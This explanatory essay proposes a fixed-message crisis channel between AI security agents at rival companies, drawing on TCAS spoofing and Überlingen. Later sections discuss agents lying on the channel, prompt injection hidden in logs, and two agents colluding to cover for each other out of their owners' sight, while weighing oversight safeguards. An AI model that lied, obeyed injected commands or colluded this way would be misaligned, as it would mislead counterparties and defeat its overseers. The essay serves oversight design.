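Under current FAA guidance, pilots follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and a controller who knows that a crew is doing so must not order anything contrary. Engineers also changed the software so that it can better reverse its advice when both aircraft are descending. The lesson for AI agents is that their owners should decide beforehand whose instruction prevails, and that their human supervisors should learn immediately what the agents have agreed.

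### Phantom aircraft

In January 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* that an attacker with suitable radio equipment could use forged signals to make imaginary aircraft appear on a crew's TCAS display and trigger instructions to climb or descend. CISA had no remedy for this flaw. A second flaw let an attacker pose as a ground station and switch the instructions off, but airlines could fix that with newer equipment. Researchers had demonstrated both attacks in a laboratory, but CISA thought them unlikely outside one and knew of no real case.

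Under some conditions, a forged signal could make an aircraft with TCAS more likely to collide than one without it, according to *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* (2020). *Safety vs. Security* (2019) raises the possibility that repeated false alarms might lead crews to switch the system off. The rule that pilots must obey TCAS, the remedy for Überlingen, also makes it more important to know that a message is genuine. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) points out that controllers may not interfere with TCAS instructions, which gives a forged one more effect.

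False alarms can happen without an attacker. On 1 March 2025, several crews landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about aircraft that were not there, and one crew reported "something diving straight onto us". Senator Ted Cruz blamed tests of anti-drone equipment by the Secret Service and the Navy, which had used a frequency close to that of TCAS despite an FAA warning, according to Fortune (2025). The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA had found that the service ran its equipment outside the agreed limits.

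### A design for two companies

Suppose two companies want a crisis channel between their security agents, which watch for intruders and can act within seconds. Each company would run a single endpoint. Engineers would exchange cryptographic keys in person, and the endpoint would sign and number every message so that an outsider could not forge a message or usefully replay an old one, a protection TCAS lacks. A signature proves which company's endpoint sent a message, but not which model wrote it or whether it is true.

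The agents would be able to send only a few fixed messages.

| Message | What it means | What the receiving agent may do without a person |
|---|---|---|
| TEST | The sender is checking the line | Reply |
| IS THIS YOURS? | Suspicious activity is coming from the listed addresses | Acknowledge, then search its own records |
| OURS, STOPPING | The activity is the sender's and will end by a stated time | Watch whether it ends |
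| NOT OURS | The sender finds no such activity in its records | Continue its defence |
| PAUSE | Both sides hold off retaliation for ten minutes but keep their defences running | Accept, within a daily limit |
| PAUSE OVER | A person has ended the pause early | Resume normal rules |
| PERSON NEEDED | The sender wants the duty engineers to talk | Call its own engineer |

The list deliberately omits the word "accident" because a guilty company would use it too. An agent that sends "Ours, stopping" commits to stopping, which the other side can see within seconds. People would explain the cause afterwards. Company lawyers should also find the channel easier to accept this way, since the agent would not be admitting fault.

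To provide evidence for its later explanation, each company could send the other a fingerprint of its activity log every minute. A program calculates this short code from the log, and changing even one character of the log would produce a different code. If the company later hands over the log, the other side can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody rewrote the log after the incident. It still can't rule out that the log was false when it was written.

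The endpoints would exchange test messages every hour, as the hotline operators in Washington and Moscow did, and a missed test would alert people at both companies. The equipment should label tests automatically, because the test intrusions of 2026 suggest that agents are bad at telling whether a situation is real.

Engineers from both companies would keep a record of each claim made on the channel and whether it proved true, false or honestly mistaken. Agents that negotiate prices for either company could not see the record or use anything in it. Otherwise, a company that admitted to a faulty program might face a demand for a discount, and would keep quiet the next time.

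A duty engineer on each side would receive every message as soon as an agent sent it. Chan and colleagues call this kind of arrangement an oversight layer, a monitor combined with a way for a person to step in. TCAS similarly broadcasts its instructions to receivers on the ground.

### A faulty scan

In this invented example, a payments company and a web-hosting company have been negotiating a contract for weeks, and their purchasing agents have caught each other bluffing about rival offers. One night the hosting company runs a routine scan meant to try common passwords on its own servers. Its address list is out of date, and some of the addresses now belong to the payments company.

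| Time | Event or message |
|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | The scan starts trying passwords on the payments company's servers |
| 02:10:40 | The payments company's security agent has counted 3,000 attempts from 12 addresses. It blocks those addresses and considers cutting off the whole hosting company |
| 02:10:45 | Payments agent: IS THIS YOURS?, with the 12 addresses and the start time. Duty engineers at both companies receive an alert |
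| 02:10:46 | Hosting agent: acknowledged |
| 02:10:58 | Hosting agent: OURS, STOPPING by 02:11:10 |
| 02:11:00 | Payments agent: PAUSE for ten minutes. The hosting agent accepts |
| 02:11:08 | The attempts stop, as the payments agent can see on its own servers |
| 02:16:00 | A hosting engineer telephones, explains the outdated list and sends the log |
| 02:20:00 | A payments engineer checks the log against the fingerprints and unblocks the 12 addresses |
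| 02:21:00 | The pause runs out |

The important decision came at 02:10:40. Suppose that cutting off the hosting company would cost $200,000 in lost card payments if the scan was a mistake, and that every minute of waiting would cost $10,000 if it was a real attack. If *q* is the chance of a mistake and *t* is the wait in minutes, waiting costs less on average when:

*q* × 200,000 > (1 − *q*) × 10,000*t*

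A one-minute wait requires a *q* of only about 5 per cent, so the payments agent can wait for an answer even if it thinks an attack is much more likely. If it had to wait 15 minutes for an engineer to wake up and approve each message, *q* would have to be about 43 per cent. Few security agents would put *q* that high after 3,000 password attempts, so the payments agent would cut the hosting company off.

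A dishonest hosting company could also have sent these same messages if it had been trying to break in and stopped when it was noticed. But the lie would have gained it little, because it would have ended its own attack and identified itself as the source, while the payments company's defences stayed up throughout. The pause would be more dangerous if the scan were a distraction from an intruder already inside the payments company, so the company's agent should keep searching for one during the ten minutes.

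The channel would help less if the hosting agent answered NOT OURS because the scan was missing from its records. The payments agent would then have been told something false, and it would have no reason to wait while the attack continued. The hosting agent therefore needs a complete list of what its company is running, which many companies may not have.

### What agents might do better

Speed is the clearest advantage. An endpoint that answers every valid message would avoid delays like the one at Deir ez-Zor, where the Russian caller insisted on speaking to his usual contact. Chinese officers have to wait for their leaders to decide on a response, but an endpoint would not if the leaders had approved the list of messages in advance.

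Agents can also keep a full record of what they saw, sent and did. People arguing about a near collision at sea have to reconstruct much of this from film and memory. The record would be less complete about why an agent acted, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it.

Engineers could also test the sender itself by putting a model through hundreds of simulated crises and counting how often it lies, which is not possible with a human official. If the model sent no false message in 300 varied trials, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it would lie less than 1 per cent of the time in such situations. These tests could replace part of the long record that human channels need.

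The result would apply only to the situations in the trials, and only if the model behaved the same way when it treated the situation as real. A company would hesitate to hand its security model to a rival, so an outside auditor would probably run the trials. Chan and colleagues describe how outside auditing can fail. One firm that certified websites' privacy policies often made no checks, and a study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. They also list as an open problem how to confirm that a certificate belongs to the particular agent at the other end of the channel.

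### What human channels have that agents lack

Lying can damage an agent's reputation only if the agent has to keep the same identity. Anyone can start a new agent under a new identity, and Chan and colleagues warn of attacks in which one person creates many false identities to undermine a network. This is less of a problem in a channel with two fixed endpoints, because the reputation belongs to the company that holds the key, and the company can't easily take on a new identity. The company may still blame a lie on a faulty model, so the other side should count the lie against the company whatever the excuse.

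Updates are harder to deal with. A model's good record is weak evidence about its successor, and companies often replace models within months. If there were an even chance each year that an update made everyone disregard the old record, the largest gain at which honesty is still the better choice for a checkable claim would fall from 17.1 to about 0.8 under the honesty condition. If listeners treat the record as the company's own, most of the incentive to be honest returns, but they still don't know how the new model will behave. The company could repeat the trials before each update, or keep an older, well-tested model on the channel while it updates the others. Aviation handles a similar change by keeping the messages the same. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, gives fewer needless alarms and works fully with existing units, according to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

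Human channels have also relied on people with a personal stake, such as the Soviet admirals who expected to face the same Americans at the next review. An agent has no career and may remember nothing of last year's incident. The engineers who run the two endpoints could partly make up for this if they met regularly, went through the record together and had the authority to refuse when a manager wanted to send a false message. Whether they would refuse depends on their employer, as it did for the admirals.

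The same model might write both a company's bluffs and its crisis messages. Experiments on cheating suggest that bad habits can carry over within a conversation, and that training a model in one kind of misconduct can lead to other kinds. The simplest precaution is to run the channel on an agent that has taken no part in the bargaining, preferably using a different model. Ordinary software could fill in the addresses and times from the logs, so the agent would only choose which message to send, though it could still lie by choosing a false one. Using a separate agent doesn't help if the company wants it to lie.

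A hostile party could use the channel to send instructions disguised as information. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models sometimes follow commands hidden in text they are only supposed to read. Chan and colleagues note that interfaces built for agents would leave fewer openings for such attacks than web pages do, but that attacks through text would still be possible. Fixed messages remove most of the danger, because a program can reject anything that is not a valid code, address or time. The logs are riskier because an attacker may have written parts of them, so a person, or a separate agent with no power to act, should read them. Banning free text makes the channel safer, but it also prevents an agent from explaining an incident that the designers didn't foresee.

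Collusion is the hardest objection to answer. Privacy might help two agents settle a crisis, as it did on the human channels, but it might also let them cover for each other's mistakes or agree on something their owners would forbid. People at both companies should therefore be able to read every message. Limiting the agents to a short list of permitted messages also leaves less room for hidden meaning than free conversation, and overseers can compare the messages with what the agents did. Overseers might still miss two capable agents working together, particularly if both run on the same model.

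### A person on every message, or a short pause

Having a person approve everything an agent sends or does in response looks safest, because it gives a company a chance to catch a false message and makes collusion harder. But it also brings back the delays of the human channels, and as the scan example shows, a longer wait requires more trust in the other side. A tired engineer who gets dozens of requests a night may also approve whatever the agent suggests. Chan and colleagues caution that regular human oversight does not necessarily make an agent more trustworthy.

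It seems better to let agents act on a few reversible messages without human approval when seconds matter and mistakes do little harm. They could answer tests, acknowledge warnings, stop their own activity and accept a short pause that ends automatically. People would approve anything lasting, including explanations, promises and the release of logs, since a company cannot take back a log after a rival has read it.

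A limit on pauses would stop a rival from asking for one every ten minutes. For example, after two or three pauses in a day, the agent could require a person's approval for another. Accepting a pause must also not switch off anything that protects the company, or a false request would become worth sending.

The owners would still have to decide whether a person can overrule the channel. Aviation gives the machine priority because pilots have only seconds to act and both crews want to avoid a collision. A company has less reason to do so, since an engineer may know that a pause is helping an intruder. The engineer should be able to end the pause at any time. The agent would then send PAUSE OVER before doing anything else, so that the other side doesn't keep relying on an agreement that no longer holds, as the Boeing's TCAS unit in effect did at Überlingen. A company planning a surprise attack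 would not send that message, which is another reason to keep defences running.

Military agents are a harder case. A mutual pause seems compatible with the reported American and Chinese understanding that people should be involved in military decisions, because it withholds force rather than starting an operation. But a warship that holds fire for ten minutes could lose its chance to defend itself, and nobody could undo that loss. Commanders might accept a pause of a few seconds between unarmed drones, but would probably want a person to approve anything longer.
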